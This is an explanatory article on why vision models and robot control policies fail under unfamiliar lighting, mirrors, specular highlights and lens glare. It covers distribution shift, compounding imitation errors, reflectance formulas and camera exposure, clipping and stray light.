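# Why computer vision fails under unfamiliar lighting, reflections and specular highlights

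## Why a vision model can fail when its surroundings change

Computer vision uses software to extract information from images, such as what an object is, how far away it is, or where a robot should place its gripper. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that engineers set by training on example images. These models often perform well on new images that resemble the examples, but much worse when the light changes or a surface shines or reflects the scene.

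In a Peking University experiment reported in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed a Franka arm, a common research robot, to place a red block on top of a blue one. The arm used two colour cameras, one overlooking the table and one on its wrist. A trial succeeded if the red block stayed in place for at least three seconds after the gripper let go. The two control models tested, π0.5 and FastWAM, each succeeded in 8 of 10 trials on an ordinary table but failed all 10 on a mirrored tabletop. The models, instruction, camera settings and starting layouts were the same in both conditions, and the movement that stacks the blocks is nearly the same on both tables, so the main difference was in the camera images.

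### Training on examples

A vision model is a function f that takes an image x and returns an answer f(x). To train one, engineers collect n images with their correct answers y and choose a loss L, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Training then adjusts the model until the average loss on the examples is small:

average loss = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this average the empirical risk and contrast it with the true risk, the expected loss over every input the model could receive. If new images come from the same source as the examples, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as n grows, and a model that does well on the examples will also do well in use. If they come from a different source, this argument for the method no longer holds.

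An average also gives little weight to rare cases. Suppose one training image in a thousand shows a mirrored table. A model that is wrong on every such image and right on all the others has an error rate of only 0.1%. If no training image shows a mirrored table, the problem is worse, because two models can agree on every training image, and so have the same average loss, but differ completely on mirrored tables. The model that training produces depends on the network's design and on regularities in the training images, including shortcuts such as identifying an object by its usual background.

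*From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on the theory of deep learning, deals with the question of when low error in training implies low error under new conditions. The answer in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is "never 'always'". Its reasoning amounts to splitting the loss in use into parts:

loss in use = loss on the examples + sampling gap + shift gap

The sampling gap exists because the examples are a finite sample of the training conditions. The shift gap is the difference between the model's expected loss under the conditions of use and under the training conditions. Collecting more examples of the same kind shrinks the sampling gap but not the shift gap. Developers usually test a model by measuring its accuracy on images set aside from the same collection. Those images share the training conditions, so the test does not measure the shift gap.

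### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which engineers trained a model and those it meets in use. To define it formally, write the probability of an image together with its correct answer as

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

Here p(x) describes how often each image occurs, and p(y|x) describes which answer is correct for a given image. In the ideal case, a change of lighting alters p(x) but not p(y|x). Statisticians call this covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The correct label for a cat is the same in a cartoon, just as the correct label for a red block is the same under a yellow lamp. Tamang and colleagues separate this from cases where p(y|x) itself changes, as when a classifier whose only categories are cat and dog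 is shown a fox. Inputs unlike anything in the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

Covariate shift can be mild or severe. In mild shift, only the proportions of different inputs change. For example, dim kitchens might make up 1% of the training images, while a household robot spends half its working hours in them. In severe shift, the new inputs lie outside what the training data covered, so the model has to extrapolate. *Contextures* (2025) argues that studying changes in proportion is enough for foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data. This is plausible for photographs from the web, which include plenty of mirrors and night scenes. It is less convincing for robots because, as Kadam and Parsa (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, robot learning has historically relied on datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than internet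 data. A model may have been trained on thousands of pictures of mirrors but no examples of moving a gripper above one.

### Curated images and images in the wild

Shift often arises because people select training images. A photographer picks the subject, finds a clear view, arranges or waits for the light and deletes the failures. Whoever builds the dataset then removes more images, and the result is called curated data. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a handwriting collection whose makers discard illegible characters, although some characters are more likely than others to be illegible on paper.

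A camera on a robot or a car produces in-the-wild images instead. It records whatever is in front of it at a fixed rate, which is 30 frames per second for the cameras on the Franka arm. A photographer would discard many of these frames because the sun is shining into the lens, the object is a silhouette, or the wrist camera is ten centimetres from a steel bowl.

The difference is one of degree, because web images vary far more than studio images, but somebody still took each one and chose to post it. Recordings of robot tasks are also selective. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure as collecting successful demonstrations from an expert, so failed attempts do not enter the data. Poor lighting is probably under-represented too, since an operator who cannot see the workspace properly will tend to switch on a lamp before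 recording.

### Kinds of lighting effect

Lighting can disturb a vision model in several ways, and the simplest are changes in the level, colour and direction of the light. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) note in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* that low light can leave an object without enough detail, that a switch from daylight to artificial light alters how colours appear, and that a bright overhead lamp can cast a strong shadow. Changes in direction are the hardest of the three to handle because they move shading and shadow edges, whereas a dimmer or yellower lamp affects the image more evenly. Still, the object's outline and texture survive unless the change is extreme. When the model fails, it typically mislabels the object or misses it.

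A specular highlight is the small bright spot where a shiny surface reflects a light source towards the camera. It hides the surface's own colour there. Unlike a painted mark, it also slides across the object when the camera moves, which can mislead any method that estimates distance by matching points between two views.

Mirrors cause a different problem, because a reflected object is not where it appears to be, even though its colours may be right, its edges sharp and the object easy to recognise. Liu and colleagues stress that this differs from the usual robustness tests, such as changes of lighting, which alter appearance, because a mirror duplicates the objects that matter for the task at other places in the image. A model completely unaffected by changes in brightness and colour could still send a gripper towards the reflection of a block.

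Lens glare arises inside the camera when light from a low sun or a strong lamp, sometimes outside the frame, scatters between the glass surfaces of the lens. It produces a pale veil that lowers contrast over much of the image, or bright patches that correspond to no object in the scene. Shading the lens with a hand can remove glare, but not a highlight or a mirror image.

Severe glare can also break the formal definition, which assumes that each image still has the same correct answer. If glare turns a red block and a blue block into the same white patch, both scenes give the same image x. If the two scenes are equally common, no model can name the colour correctly more than half the time. Baek and colleagues found this kind of loss when they displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with many camera settings.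 Some of the photographs had lost essential visual features. They argue that later processing cannot recover these features because it is limited by the electrical signal from the sensor. Their set-up leaves out part of the problem, because the lamps could not move the shadows or highlights on the objects in the pictures.

Mirrors can also break the assumption. A photograph of a clean mirror that fills the frame may be indistinguishable from a direct photograph of a room, so the image alone may not show whether a block is really at a given spot. A visible mirror edge or a second camera often resolves the ambiguity. A better model can help when the needed information is still in the image, but otherwise only different sensing can.

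### From image classifiers to robot policies

Researchers have measured these effects on several kinds of system. An image classifier assigns each image a category, and its accuracy is the share of images it gets right. A depth estimator predicts a distance for each pixel, so its errors place surfaces too near or too far away.

A robot policy is a model that maps camera images and other inputs to robot actions. Kadam and Parsa write it as

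π(Aₜ | oₜ)

where oₜ contains the current images, the written instruction and the robot's own joint state, and Aₜ is a short sequence, or "chunk", of future actions. Many policies learn purely from demonstrations, recorded examples that a person usually performs by steering the robot. The training is the same averaging as before, with the person's action as the correct answer. One early system learned fine two-handed skills from only 50 demonstrations, a number that leaves little room for variety in lighting.

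A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a model with broader training, on images and text from the web. Engineers train it further to output robot actions, hoping its general knowledge carries over. The π0.5 model in the block-stacking test is a VLA. World action models mostly start from a video generator and predict future observations together with actions. A survey, *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), separates the two on this point, since a VLA predicts actions without explicitly modelling the states that will follow. FastWAM, a world action model, did no better than π0.5 on the mirrored table, although training in how scenes change might be expected to help a model cope with reflections, which move predictably.

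An agentic policy uses a general-purpose model that calls robot tools. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three camera views, the robot's state and a tool that moves the gripper to a requested position, with no robot-specific training for the test. Astra averaged a 22.48% success rate over 2,100 trials on the 42 simulated tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark, higher than all 40 public robot policies on the leaderboard. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% with the same tools. Astra did well on tasks that required understanding but poorly on those that required precision. The general models also received written task descriptions that the robot policies did not, so the comparison between them is not quite even.

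The success rate is the percentage of trials in which the robot completes its task. Researchers report changes in percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 60% is 20 points. A near miss counts as zero, which is why RoboDojo also reports a score with partial credit (28.97 out of 100 for Astra). A policy that starts at 20% can lose at most 20 points, so a small drop sometimes reflects a low starting rate more than a robust policy. If the block-stacking trials are independent, eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 44% to 97%, and zero in ten with a rate of up to about 31%. These ranges do not overlap, so the drop on the mirrored table is very unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain.

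### Why errors cost more in a robot

A classifier that mislabels one photograph doesn't change the next one, but a robot's mistake can change what its camera sees next. A robot that reaches to the wrong place may push the block aside, obstruct its own camera or knock something over. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a failure can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan.

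Small errors can build on one another in this way, a problem called compounding errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert's demonstrations contain, and mistakes don't affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes over T steps is Tε. But a single mistake can carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covers, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can affect up to T steps, so the expected number can reach T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

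The T²ε bound is a worst case for actions that are scored as either right or wrong, but a robot arm's movements vary continuously. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for simple policies the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. They also found ways to avoid this growth, including sufficiently varied demonstrations and action chunking, in which the robot carries out several actions before using a new image. Zeng and colleagues studied why robots do better with long chunks. Compounding errors played a part, but in their experiments it mattered much more that human demonstrators rely on memory, which most policies lack. During a long chunk, however, the robot may move for half a second or more without correcting itself.

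Feedback can also help. Zhang and colleagues recorded episodes in which Astra changed its movements after observing the results of earlier ones. For policies that learn from demonstrations, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a method that lets the policy act, asks an expert for the correct action in each situation it reaches, adds those answers to the training data and trains the policy again. If the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, instead of T².

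The T²ε bound does not account for unfamiliar lighting, because ε is the error rate under the conditions of the demonstrations. When the light changes, the error rate can rise at the first frame, before the robot has moved, and the bound does not limit how much it rises. DAgger does not solve this by itself, because it only adds training data from the lighting in which the robot was working at the time.

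## How light, material and viewpoint set the pixel values

A pixel's brightness depends on how much light the surface in view sends towards the camera. That amount depends on the lamp, the material, the tilt of the surface and, if the surface is shiny, the position of the camera. A vision model receives only the combined result, so it cannot always work out the object from the image. A few standard formulas show why, and how much a pixel can change while the object stays the same.

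### Matte surfaces

Paper, unglazed clay and matte paint look about equally bright from every direction, because light enters the material and scatters many times before it comes out again. A surface that behaves exactly like this is called Lambertian, after Johann Heinrich Lambert, who published the rule for its brightness in 1760. The rule depends on how squarely the surface faces the lamp. A beam one centimetre wide covers one centimetre of a surface that faces it, but two centimetres of a surface tilted by 60 degrees, so each point on the tilted surface gets half as much light. In general:

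diffuse brightness = ρ × cos θ

Here ρ is the albedo and θ is the angle between the direction to the lamp and the surface normal (the line perpendicular to the surface). If n and l are vectors of length one along the normal and towards the lamp, cos θ is their dot product, n·l. If the dot product is negative, the surface faces away from the lamp and its brightness is zero.

Suppose pixel values are proportional to the light reaching the camera, and a perfectly white matte surface facing the lamp has the value 1. A dark plastic casing with an albedo of 0.1, lit from 30 degrees off its normal, then has a diffuse brightness of 0.1 × cos 30°, or about 0.087. If the angle grows to 60 degrees, the value falls to 0.05, a drop of more than 40% with the same material and lamp.

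When the lamp is close, its distance from the surface also affects the pixel values. In *Real-Time Depth Refinement for Specular Objects*, Or-El, Hershkovitz and colleagues (2015) modelled a depth scanner that lights the scene with its own infrared projector. They divided the projector's contribution by the square of its distance from the surface, so a surface twice as far away receives a quarter as much of its light. They also added a constant for ambient light, which arrives from all sides.

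### Shiny surfaces and the position of the camera

Most surfaces also reflect some light at the boundary with the air, before it can enter the material. This light leaves mostly in the mirror direction. A common description of it in computer graphics is the Blinn-Phong model, which uses the half-way vector h, the direction midway between the lamp and the camera as seen from the surface. If h coincides with the normal, the camera is exactly in the mirror direction and the highlight is at its brightest. The full formula is

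brightness = ρ (n·l) + k (n·h)ᵖ

where k is the strength of the highlight and the exponent p sets how sharp it is. The second term fits the look of real highlights conveniently but does not come from the physics of light.

Suppose the plastic casing has a highlight strength of 0.8 and an exponent of 50. The lamp stays where it was. The camera starts in the mirror direction and swings around the same point on the casing, in the plane containing the lamp and the normal.

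| Camera's angle from the mirror direction | Half-way vector's angle from the normal | Diffuse part | Highlight | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0.087 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 20° | 10° | 0.087 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 40° | 20° | 0.087 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The pixel value falls by a factor of seven although neither the casing nor the lamp has changed. A wrist camera ten centimetres from the casing would move about seven centimetres over this drop. The value changes faster on a glossier surface. With an exponent of 500, moving the camera 10 degrees, or less than two centimetres, lowers the value from 0.89 to about 0.21.

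A camera two metres away would have to move 20 times as far for the same effect, so highlights are steadier for a distant fixed camera. The highlights still move when the robot turns the casing. Turning the casing by 10 degrees turns its normal by 10 degrees, whereas swinging the camera by 10 degrees turns the half-way vector by only five.

Plastic can have a highlight strength of 0.8 even though its surface reflects only about 4% of the light that arrives head-on. The reflected light leaves in a narrow range of directions, while diffuse light spreads over all of them. In a version of Phong's earlier model, the brightness at the centre of the highlight is t(n + 1)/2, where t is the fraction of light reflected at the surface and n is that model's exponent. With t = 0.04 and n = 39, the brightness is 0.8.

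As the exponent rises, the highlight shrinks towards a sharp image of the lamp. A perfect mirror is the limiting case. It has no diffuse reflection, and each pixel shows whatever lies in the mirror direction, whether lamp, wall or block. A highlight on a smooth surface is therefore also a mirror image, and it appears at a different depth from the surface.

### The colours of the two reflections

Shafer (1984), in *Using Color to Separate Reflection Components*, applied the same division to colour. In this dichromatic ("two-colour") model, the light L that leaves a surface is

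L = mₛ cₛ(λ) + m_d c_d(λ)

The subscripts s and d mark the specular and diffuse parts. Each c is a colour, meaning a fixed mixture of wavelengths λ, and each m is an amount that depends only on the angles between lamp, surface and camera. Moving the camera changes the amounts but not the colours.

The diffuse colour depends on the lamp and on the object's pigment, which absorbs some wavelengths more than others. The specular light reflects off the surface without reaching the pigment. Shafer gives the example of acrylic, whose surface reflects between 3.8% and 4.1% of the light across the visible spectrum. Because this reflectance varies so little with wavelength, researchers often assume that the highlight has exactly the lamp's colour, which Shafer's model allows but does not require.

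A red plastic block has an albedo of 0.5 for red light and 0.05 for green and blue, and a white lamp lights it from 30 degrees off the normal. Without a highlight, its red value is 10 times its green value. At its centre, the highlight used above adds 0.8 to every channel, which lowers the ratio to about 1.5 and makes the block look pale pink. At its faint edge, the highlight adds only 0.04 to each channel, but the ratio still falls to about 6. A model that relies on colour can therefore make errors well outside the area a person would call a highlight.

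The dichromatic model also suggests a way to undo the effect. On a graph with axes for red, green and blue, all pixels from one evenly coloured object lie within a flat parallelogram, whose sides point along the diffuse and specular colours. A program that fits this parallelogram can calculate how much diffuse and specular reflection each pixel contains, but this requires knowing which pixels belong to the same object. Clipping also causes problems in very bright highlights because, as *Hyperspectral Intrinsic Decomposition* (2026) points out, it leaves the recorded value below the true sum of the diffuse and specular parts.

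The basic model also leaves out light that bounces from one object to another, an omission Shafer called "not realistic at all". It assumes a single light source, though an extension adds a constant for ambient light. Outdoors, sunlight is yellowish and the ambient light from the sky is bluish. An object that moves into shadow loses the sunlight but keeps the skylight, so it becomes bluer as well as darker.

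The model does not apply to metals. Light does not enter a metal and come out again, so a clean copper pan has practically no diffuse reflection, and the camera records a tinted and often distorted image of the room. Moving the pan to another kitchen can change nearly all of its pixel values.

### Reflection at shallow angles

The fraction of light that a surface reflects also depends on the angle at which the light arrives. The exact relation comes from equations that Augustin-Jean Fresnel published in 1823. Schlick (1994), in *An Inexpensive BRDF Model for Physically-based Rendering*, introduced a much simpler approximation:

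F(θ) = r + (1 − r)(1 − cos θ)⁵

Here F is the reflected fraction, θ is the angle between the incoming light and the normal, and r is the fraction reflected when the light arrives head-on. If r is 4%, the formula gives 7% at 60 degrees, 41% at 80 degrees and 100% at 90 degrees. Fresnel's equations give about 39% at 80 degrees for a typical plastic or glass, so the approximation is close. Hoffman (2019) found in *Fresnel Equations Considered Harmful* that the approximation's average colour error is also small for most metals.

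This explains much of the glare from a road when the sun is low. When the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, its light hits the road at 80 degrees from the normal. Asphalt with an albedo of 0.1 scatters a tenth of that light in all directions. Its surface reflects about four times as much, mostly forwards and at a shallow angle, towards any car driving into the sun. Because asphalt is rough, the reflection spreads into a long bright streak, which a film of water makes sharper. White lane markings lose contrast in the streak because the surface reflection hardly depends on the pigment underneath.

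Because of the same effect, a varnished table can look almost matte to a camera directly overhead but show reflections of the objects on it to a camera near table height. The Blinn-Phong formula doesn't reproduce this if k is a fixed number, so graphics programs usually use Schlick's formula to vary the highlight strength with the angle.

### Why one image cannot separate paint from light

All these formulas compute the image from a known scene. A vision model has to infer the scene from the image, and the answer is often ambiguous. A matte surface with a pixel value of 0.087 might have an albedo of 0.1 and be lit by a lamp 30 degrees off the normal. It might also have an albedo of 0.2 with the lamp 64 degrees off the normal, or be white paper in a dim corner.

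Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, write the image of a matte scene as a product:

I(x, y) = r(x, y) × s(x, y)

At each point (x, y), the recorded brightness I is the reflectance (albedo) r times the shading s, which depends on the light source and the tilt of the surface. An image with a million pixels therefore gives a million equations for two million unknowns. Adelson and Pentland conclude that any method for separating reflectance from shading must make assumptions about regularities in the natural world.

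Adelson and Pentland illustrate the choice between possible scenes with a theatre workshop asked to build one that matches a picture of nine grey patches. A painter could paint the patches on a flat sheet of metal for $193. A lighting designer could aim nine specially shaped spotlights at a plain white sheet for $278. For $155, a sheet-metal worker could bend unpainted metal so that each facet has the right brightness, but the result would look right from only one position. The cheapest solution, at $47, is to paint a few stripes on a square of metal and fold it into a zigzag, which is also what people see when they look at the picture. Adelson and Pentland admit that they chose the prices to get this result. But without prices of some kind, they would have no reason to prefer the folded sheet, since all four scenes match the picture equally well.

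### No useful measurement is unaffected by lighting

*In search of illumination invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proves that no property of an image both identifies the object and stays the same under any light, even if the object is matte and lit by a single distant lamp.

An illumination invariant is a function of an image that has the same value for all images of an object, whatever the lighting. Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs showed that for any two images, such as a photograph of a teapot and a photograph of a shoe, some matte object would look exactly like the first under one lamp and exactly like the second under another. An illumination invariant must therefore have the same value for both images. Since this is true of every pair of images, the invariant has the same value for all images and can't be used to distinguish any two objects.

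The proof constructs the object. If l₁ and l₂ point towards the two lamps, with lengths that give the lamps' brightness, Lambert's rule requires at each point that

I = ρ (n·l₁) and J = ρ (n·l₂)

Multiplying the first equation by n·l₂ and the second by n·l₁ makes the right-hand sides equal, and the albedo drops out:

(I l₂ − J l₁)·n = 0

This equation constrains only the tilt of the surface. Given starting heights along one edge, a computer can follow the tilt across the image and obtain a complete smooth surface. Either of the original equations then gives the albedo at each point.

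For example, suppose the first lamp shines from the far left, the second shines from the direction of the camera, and both images vary only from left to right. The slope of the surface at each point is then I/J, where I is the pixel value under the first lamp and J is the value under the second. If I is 0.6 and J is 0.3, the surface rises two units for every unit to the right, and its albedo is 0.67. If both values are 0.3, the slope is one and the albedo is 0.42.

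In the proof, one can choose the starting heights so that no part of the surface shades another. If an albedo comes out above one, a brighter lamp lowers it. Light bouncing between parts of the object would make the match slightly inexact, but Chen and colleagues show that using a darker object and brighter lamps makes this effect arbitrarily small. A match this close is enough to rule out every invariant that changes smoothly with the image. The proof requires smooth images with no completely black pixels, which is a mild restriction.

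Shiny surfaces make the problem worse, because a curved mirror can show almost anything in the right surroundings. A film projector can likewise put any picture on a plain wall. The theorem is surprising because it holds without mirrors or projectors.

The objects in the proof are very unusual, though. One that looked like a teapot under one lamp and a shoe under another would need surface relief and paint designed to match each other, and a second camera would usually reveal the illusion. The theorem rules out certainty from a single image, but good guesses are still possible.

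Chen and colleagues looked for a measurement that lighting usually changes very little, and chose the direction in which brightness increases fastest at each point of the image. On a flat painted surface, this direction is the same under any distant lamp, because the lamp scales all brightness differences by the same positive factor. On a curved surface without paint, the direction can change with the lighting, but it tends to follow the direction in which the surface bends most.

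To measure how reliable this is, they photographed 20 objects, including a telephone and a computer keyboard, under each of 64 flashes. They then used the resulting statistics to recognise the faces of 10 people, with one front-lit training image per person. When the lamp was 50 to 77 degrees off the camera's axis, the method misidentified 1.4% of the images. Matching by overall pixel similarity misidentified 65%, even with more training images. Statistics from household objects worked for faces, so the regularity is fairly general, but it depends on which surfaces are common and isn't guaranteed by the laws of optics.

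### Nine images for a known matte object

The theorem applies when the object is unknown. If a program already has the shape and albedo of a matte object, or several images of it under different lights, the possibilities are much narrower. Ronen Basri and David Jacobs, the latter also a co-author of the theorem, showed that nine basis images are nearly enough to reproduce the object under any distant lighting. *Nine Points of Light* describes the result, which applies to convex objects, those without hollows or projecting parts. For a fixed camera,

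image ≈ a₁B₁ + a₂B₂ + … + a₉B₉

The basis images B₁ to B₉ depend only on the object, and the nine numbers a₁ to a₉ depend only on the lighting. A program can test whether a photograph shows the object by finding the nine numbers that fit best and measuring the remaining error.

Nine numbers are enough to describe the lighting on a matte surface because the surface blurs it. Each point collects light from half of all directions, so small details in the lighting average out. Lighting can be written as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are patterns over the sphere of directions that become finer as their degree rises. There is one pattern of degree 0, three of degree 1 and five of degree 2, nine in all. These nine account for 99.2% of the cosine rule's response, measured by its squared size, so finer patterns in the lighting have little effect on the image.

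Shiny surfaces blur the lighting much less than matte ones. By the same 99.2% standard, a highlight with an exponent of 50 needs roughly 60 patterns, and one with an exponent of 500 needs roughly 600. A mirror does not blur the lighting at all, so no fixed number of patterns is enough. Highlights also depend on the direction of the camera, so when the camera moves, a program has to recalculate the values in a shiny object's basis images. For a matte object, it only has to move the existing values to new positions.

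The argument also fails for cast shadows. On a convex object, the tilt of the surface determines which light reaches a point, but a cup's handle can block the lamp from one point and leave a neighbouring point with the same tilt fully lit. According to *Nine Points of Light*, a fairly small number of basis images still works well with cast shadows, although somewhat more are needed than without them. Shadows from other things, such as a robot's own arm, are harder to include because their shapes do not depend on the object.

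### Choosing the likeliest scene

When several scenes could have produced an image, a model has to choose between them by how common they are. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to do so:

p(scene | image) ∝ p(image | scene) × p(scene)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The term p(image | scene) is the probability that a given scene would produce the image, and p(scene) is the probability of that scene before the image is considered. If the folded sheet and the nine spotlights match the picture equally well, p(image | scene) is the same for both, so the one with the higher p(scene) is the more probable explanation. In the workshop example, the prices represent p(scene), with lower prices for more common scenes.

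People may rely on similar knowledge. In *Real-world illumination and the perception of surface reflectance properties*, Fleming, Dror and Adelson (2003) discuss the idea that observers have a tacit sense of what real-world lighting is usually like, and that this helps them tell metal from plastic.

Training a neural network has an effect similar to applying Bayes' rule, even if the network does not contain the rule. Suppose that 95% of the small white patches in the training images are highlights, the rest are white paint, and the network cannot tell them apart. It will make the fewest errors by calling every patch a highlight. In a hospital full of white enamel dishes, the proportions might be reversed, and a network that still called every patch a highlight would be wrong about 95% of them.

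### When white paint looks like a highlight

Programs that detect highlights make this mistake. *Disparity Estimation of Planar Reflective Surfaces Using Specular Reflections* (2026) describes two common approaches. One marks the brightest pixels in the image, and the other marks bright pixels with low colour saturation, meaning nearly equal red, green and blue values. White paint under a white lamp meets both conditions. If the dark plastic casing is grey, the centre of its highlight has a pixel value of 0.89 in all three channels, the same as matte white paint with an albedo of 0.89 that faces the lamp.

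The dichromatic model also fails on white paint. It uses colour to separate the highlight from the light scattered by the paint, but white paint scatters light of the same colour as the lamp. The pixel colours therefore plot as a line instead of a parallelogram, and the plot no longer shows how much of each pixel is highlight.

A program can still use other clues, such as the blurred edge of many highlights or the shape of the object, but these do not always prevent errors. *UnReflectAnything*, a highlight-removal model from 2025, sometimes mistakes white anatomical structures in endoscopy images for highlights and paints over them. It can do the same to bright sky in outdoor images. The paper *UnReflectAnything* (2025) traces the problem to the training data, in which the developers had used brightness to mark highlights, so the model learned to treat bright areas as highlights.

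Comparing several views of a scene can help separate highlights from paint, because only highlights move across a surface when the viewpoint changes. Elkhouly, Tsesmelis and colleagues (2021) tested this in *LIGHTS* on 2,603 computer-generated views of 18 interiors. They used generated images because people find it hard to mark highlights accurately in real rooms with many lamps. Their method compares the brightness of the same patch of surface across views. It scored 0.040 on the full set (higher is better), against 0.031 for a single-image detector. On a smaller set of 336 views, the scores were 0.050 and 0.028, but an older multi-view method scored only 0.015. All of these scores are very low, and their absolute size is hard to interpret because they were calculated in an unusual way. The new method was noticeably better on white objects, but it was given the room's exact shape, which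 a robot would have to estimate.

Knowing the lamp's position also helps a program estimate highlights. Or-El and colleagues knew it because their scanner supplied its own infrared light, and they used a rough depth map to work out which parts of the object could produce a highlight. In simulations with six objects, they compared their highlight estimates with estimates made under ordinary lighting, where the program had to infer the light's direction. The known infrared source gave the better estimate for all six objects. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the typical error for one figurine was 2.0 with the infrared source and between 11.6 and 12.8 under ordinary lighting. The advantage was smaller for a model of a pumpkin, with an error of 10.0 with the infrared source and between 13.7 and 16.1 under ordinary lighting.

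## What the camera changes before the model sees the image

The formulas in the previous section describe the light leaving a surface. A camera processes this light in several steps before a model receives the image, and most cameras adjust some of these steps automatically. A room can therefore become ten times darker while the image hardly changes, and a single reflection can darken most of the frame even though the lamps stay the same.

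Leaving out noise, and in suitable units, the value v that a sensor records at a pixel is

v = min(1, G × t × (L + S) / N²)

Here L is the light from the matching point in the scene and S is stray light from elsewhere. The camera controls the exposure time t, the gain G and the f-number N, which describes the size of the lens opening. The sensor cannot record a value above 1.

### Stray light in the lens

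Because of the scattering that causes lens glare, even a point of light in focus reaches more than one pixel. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this with a function of the distance r from the correct pixel:

spread(r) = a δ(r) + b exp(−c rᵈ)

The first term is the light that lands in the right place, since δ(r) is zero everywhere else. The second is a faint glow whose constants depend on the camera and lens. It extends far enough that a bright pixel in one corner can affect the opposite corner.

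The glow from one bright point is weak, but the glow from all the points in a large bright area adds up. Talvala, Adams and colleagues measured this glow in *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* by turning three cameras past a white LED. They then simulated the range of brightness that a Canon single-lens reflex camera could capture by combining several exposures. With only a point of light in view, the range was nearly 20 stops, or about a million to one (each stop is a factor of two). When a bright source covered half the view, the range fell to 9 stops, or about 500 to one, and a compact camera's range was only 7 stops.

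In a single photograph from a good camera, stray light is usually too faint to register if nothing in the image is overexposed, but robots and cars often have cheaper lenses. Alam and colleagues note that makers of driving cameras use simple lenses without anti-glare coatings to limit cost and size. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) describes a veil of stray light that lowers contrast even in normal light. A better sensor does not solve this. According to *Measuring the impact of flare light on Dynamic Range* (2018), some sensors can record a brightness range of a million to one or more, but stray light usually keeps complete cameras well below that.

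Suppose a black gripper has a brightness of 0.02 and the bolt it holds has a brightness of 0.04, so the bolt is twice as bright. If stray light adds 0.1 to both, the values become 0.12 and 0.14, and the bolt is only 17% brighter. A program could subtract the 0.1 if it knew the amount exactly, but noise and rounding errors would remain. In an example from Talvala and colleagues, the stray light at a pixel is 15 times the true value. A sensor with 256 brightness levels then has only about 16 left for the true value.

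### Exposure time, aperture, gain and noise

A camera in a dim room can compensate in three ways, each with a side effect. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A gripper travelling at 20 centimetres per second moves almost 7 millimetres in a thirtieth of a second, the longest exposure possible at 30 frames per second. A wider lens opening, or aperture, admits more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. A larger f-number means a smaller opening, so f/16 admits about a tenth as much light as f/5. Gain, which photographers set as ISO, amplifies both the signal and the noise after the sensor has collected the light.

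*Towards Low Light Enhancement with RAW Images* (2021) divides sensor noise into shot noise and read noise. Shot noise exists because light arrives as separate photons, at random times. If a pixel collects n photons on average, the number typically varies by about √n. With 10,000 photons, that is 100, or 1% of the signal. With a tenth of the light, the pixel collects 1,000 photons and the variation is about 32, or 3.2%. A tenfold gain restores the original brightness, but the image is about three times as grainy. Read noise comes from the electronics and matters most in the darkest areas.

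### Why later brightening cannot restore a clipped highlight

Clipping is the loss of detail where light is too bright or too dark for the image to record. Suppose a camera photographs the dark plastic casing from the previous section at four times the highest exposure that would keep detail in its highlight. A program then tries to undo the overexposure by dividing every value by four.

| | Centre of highlight | Part-way down | Outside highlight |
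|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the lower exposure | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.087 |
| Light at four times the exposure | 3.56 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| Recorded value | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| After division by four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.087 |

The program recovers the original values for the casing but not for the highlight. Two points in the highlight that differed by a factor of two now have the same value, and multiplying both by the same number keeps them equal. The program can estimate the missing values from the surroundings, but the recording is consistent with any two values of 1 or more.

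Clipping can also change colours. The red block from the previous section has a red value of 0.43 and a green value of 0.043 outside its highlight, a ratio of 10. At four times the exposure, the red value clips at 1 while the green value rises to 0.17, so the ratio falls to about 6 and the block looks paler.

Cameras also lose detail in dark areas. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a camera that records 256 evenly spaced levels rounds both 0.0005 and 0.0015 down to zero. Brightening the image later can't restore the difference, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

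### How one reflection can darken the frame

Automatic exposure adjusts the exposure time, and on some cameras also the aperture or gain, to keep the average brightness of the image steady. *SEE* (2025), a paper on brightness correction, defines an accurate exposure as one whose finished image has a mean pixel value between 0.4 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

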